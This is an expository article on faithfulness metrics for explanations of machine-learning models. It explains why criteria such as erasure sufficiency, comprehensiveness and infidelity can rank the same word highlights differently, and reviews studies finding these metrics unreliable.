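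Another test uses pairs of texts that differ by a small edit. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP and related methods to features inside a language model instead of to words. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the methods scored 0.792 at locating sentiment added by an edit, but only 0.520 at locating sentiment removed by one. Token highlights have a more basic version of this problem because they can't mark a word that isn't there. If a model classifies "a great film" as positive partly because "not" is absent, no set of highlighted words can express that reason directly.

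## Why criteria rank the same highlights differently

Two scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* ranked four explanations of one network's output for the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The method that deletes each word in turn and records the change ranked first on erasure sufficiency, and LIME ranked last. Their positions were reversed when the explanations were scored by the share of words that must be deleted to change the prediction.

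Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and some input, they strictly rank two explanations in opposite orders. One case is enough, so two criteria can agree on nearly every text and still be rank-non-equivalent. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this holds for every pairing of erasure sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third criterion called infidelity, so the choice among these criteria can change which explanation ranks higher.

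### Words that are enough and words that are needed

Suppose a network gives the review "Great cast, wonderful script, not dull" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and either "great" or "wonderful" is enough to keep it there. Highlighting "great" then scores 0 on both erasure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because the probability doesn't drop whether the network sees only "great" or everything except "great". A score of 0 is good for sufficiency but bad for comprehensiveness.

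Suppose also that the network gives a probability of 0.40 for "not" alone and 0.70 for "Great cast, wonderful script, dull", which is the text without "not". Highlighting "not" then has an erasure sufficiency of 0.55 and a comprehensiveness of 0.25. "Great" is the better highlight by erasure sufficiency, and "not" is better by comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. "Great" alone is enough for the prediction, but the network can make the same prediction without it. Deleting "not" weakens the prediction, even though "not" alone isn't enough for it.

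The two scores can rank a review's highlights differently only if some words' effects depend on other words. In a bag-of-words linear model, each word has a fixed weight. The model's confidence on the highlighted words rises with the sum of their weights, and its confidence on the remaining words falls as that sum rises, so both scores rank the highlights by that sum.

Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four features, which can stand for four words. The table shows their numbers converted to probabilities. The model's confidence is 1.00 when all four words are present, and each highlight marks two of them.

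| Words marked | Confidence on these words | Confidence on the rest | Erasure sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.000 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.064 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.070 |

A different highlight scores best on each criterion. Highlighting words 2 and 3 gives the best (lowest) erasure sufficiency, and highlighting words 3 and 4 gives the best comprehensiveness.

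Infidelity evaluates the word scores behind a highlight. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change, so lower is better. In this example, the test deletes one word at a time, which lowers the confidence by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The scores behind the first highlight are these four numbers, so their infidelity is 0. But accurate predictions for single deletions don't show how words affect the output in combination, and the classifier's confidence is only 0.05 when it is given just the two highest-scoring words.

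All the numbers in the table are exact, so a larger sample or a better estimator would not remove the disagreement.

### Three choices behind each score

Shanklin and colleagues describe a criterion by three choices:

1. **Comparisons:** which other inputs to compare with the original text.
2. **Assessment:** which response from the model counts in the explanation's favor.
3. **Aggregation:** how to combine the results into one number.

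In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e for a text x is

Faith(e; x, s) = 𝒜 [ ℓ(x′; s) ], with x′ drawn from ν

where s is the model's score for the predicted class, ν is the distribution of comparison inputs, ℓ is the assessment and 𝒜 is the aggregation, usually an average. They rewrote eight published criteria in this form and showed that each version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

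The first four rows of the table below paraphrase their results. The last two rows are derived, because their eight criteria don't include sufficiency or consistency as Dasgupta and colleagues define them.

| Criterion | Compared with the text | Favorable response | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Altered copies of it | Word scores predict the change | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Copies with random sets of words replaced | Larger falls when the replaced words have higher scores | Correlation |
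| Comprehensiveness | The text without the highlighted words | Confidence falls | One comparison |
| Erasure sufficiency | The highlighted words alone | Confidence stays high | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | Real texts that contain the highlighted words | Same prediction | Average |
| Consistency | Real texts with the same highlight | Same prediction | Average |

Consistency doesn't quite fit the scheme, because Shanklin and colleagues require that the comparison inputs be chosen without further use of the model. Finding texts with the same highlight requires running the explainer on them, and most explainers use the model. An explainer can therefore sort the comparison texts by the model's predictions. The comma code gets perfect consistency this way, since its selector classifies each review before marking anything. Sufficiency does meet the requirement, because whether a review contains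 a comma doesn't depend on the model.

### Real texts and fragments

Sufficiency and erasure sufficiency can also rank the same highlights differently, because they usually share no comparison inputs. In the six short reviews used earlier, "great" has a local sufficiency of 2/3 as a highlight of "a great cast", because "not a great film" is negative. "Cast" has a local sufficiency of 1, because no other review contains it, so it ranks higher. Erasure sufficiency ignores the other reviews and compares the classifier's confidence on the full review with its confidence on the highlighted word alone. If that confidence is 0.9 on the full review, 0.9 on "great" and 0.5 on "cast", then "great" scores 0 and "cast" scores 0.4. Lower scores are better, so "great" ranks higher.

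The comparison inputs also help predict which trivial highlighter will get an undeservedly good score on which measure. Highlighting every word does so on both measures because it leaves almost nothing to compare the text with except the text itself. The fragment is the full text, and hardly any other review contains all its words. Highlighting only the rarest word usually gets an undeservedly good score on sufficiency alone. Few real texts contain that word, so there is again little to compare with, but the one-word fragment probably can't support the prediction.

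Conversely, a common word can score well on erasure sufficiency but poorly on sufficiency if the network treats it strangely in isolation. "Did" had excellent erasure sufficiency for the question about Tesla, but real questions containing "did" have many different answers. An empty highlight can score misleadingly well on erasure sufficiency if the model favors the predicted class on an empty input, and on sufficiency if most real texts belong to that class.

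The same reasoning applies to a test that Sarpong and Commey list as another form of faithfulness, which checks whether the word scores add up to the change in output from a baseline input. The test compares the output only with the baseline output, so the explainer described earlier passes even though it gives the whole total to the first word.

### Choosing a score for a purpose

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why criteria might disagree. People could have rival ideas of faithfulness, they could share one idea but specify it differently, or they could be measuring the same quantity with different errors. They argue that the eight criteria mainly reflect different specifications. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate, but a highlight doesn't state one. It could mean that the prediction depends on the marked words or that those words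 are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore call faithfulness an incompletely specified requirement and conclude that the choice of criterion must be justified by how people will use the explanation.

Part of this conclusion follows from how they set up the comparison. Their scheme covers only criteria that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, so it is unsurprising that all eight share a standard of accuracy. The scheme leaves out a rival idea of faithfulness, that an explanation must describe the network's internal computation. Their argument that a highlight can support several claims doesn't depend on the scheme, and it is more convincing.

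Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they deny someone credit, which has to state the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of SHAP, which divides the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among factors such as credit history. The notice then lists the factors with the largest shares.

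The choice of reference depends partly on the purpose of the notice. Applicants need to know where they fell short of approval, so Shanklin and colleagues favor a reference profile that barely qualifies. The official interpretation of the regulation supports this, since one of its example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The researchers' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

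The purpose is less helpful when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 of the 4 points to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting factor would remove all 4 points. If the record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

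Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would solve this problem but create another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. "Great" and "wonderful" have the same problem under comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions, so even a detailed legal setting narrows the choice of criterion without determining it.

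### Different aims or bad measurement

Other researchers attribute the disagreement to the scores. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four fidelity scores on decision trees trained on synthetic images. A tree's decision path shows exactly which pixels it used, so they expected every score to be perfect. On images with a black background, two correlation-based scores averaged 0.79 and 0.78 out of 1, and a score based on altering regions of the image averaged 0.22. The fourth, Infidelity, where 0 is perfect, ranged from 0 to 481. They concluded that current metrics are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

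Some of these low scores could come from a difference in aims. The researchers weighted each pixel by an impurity criterion, which reflects how well a split separates the training data. The correlation scores measure whether those weights match changes in the output, so an explanation can identify the right pixels and still score poorly. The score of 0.22 is an average fall in output, and Edin and colleagues showed for comprehensiveness that the best possible value of such an average depends on the model. But when the researchers used textured backgrounds, the correlation scores fell to 0.30 and 0.49. This fall is better evidence of a measurement problem, because the scoring and explanation methods had not changed. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the fall to out-of-distribution inputs.

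Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*. They took a simple model whose correct explanations they knew and shuffled a growing share of those explanations among the inputs. This made the explanations worse at each step, under any interpretation of what they claim, but only one of three scores worsened steadily. One of the two that didn't, the prediction gap, measures how much the output changes when the top-ranked features are altered. In another experiment, on a spam dataset, the method it ranked best changed twice as the number of altered features grew, and with one type of noise it ranked random explanations above a real method. Barr and colleagues still suggest that the right metric may depend on the application, so their results don't settle the dispute.

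Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied reliability tests from psychology to explanations of an image classifier. They deleted the most relevant pixels first and recorded the fall in confidence. Gradient times input ranked first when they replaced the pixels with the average color, and SHAP ranked first when they used random colors. No obvious purpose would justify preferring one of these replacements. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) also argues that such rankings are highly sensitive to what replaces the removed features. Shanklin and colleagues accept that this choice can be part of the claim or a measurement detail, depending on the setting.

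Tomsett and colleagues also found that each score ranked the explainers very differently from one image to the next. Agreement between images was at most 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. This is weaker evidence, because an explainer could really be more faithful on some images than on others. More worryingly, when they deleted the *least* relevant pixels first, one of the two best methods was edge detection, which ignores the classifier and is the image equivalent of a trivial highlighter. Edge detection gives low relevance to large areas of even color, and replacing those areas removes little information.

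Most of this evidence comes from images and tabular data. For text, Hase and colleagues found that erasure scores changed considerably after they trained the models on shortened inputs. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* points out a flaw in the score that put LIME first for the cop story. If a model predicts the same class for an empty text as for the full review, deleting words is less likely to change the prediction, however good the explanation is. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) warns that once flawed scores are widely used, researchers come under pressure to report them in new work too.

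Scores sometimes agree. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explainers on models that read scanned documents, using 17 metrics. Several of the faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly, while infidelity and monotonicity gave unreliable results. But metrics can also agree because they work in similar ways. According to *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), such metrics tend to produce similar rankings, so a small selection of them can be biased. The best explainer in *DocXEval* was occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the change in output. Many faithfulness metrics do nearly the same thing, which may have given occlusion an advantage.
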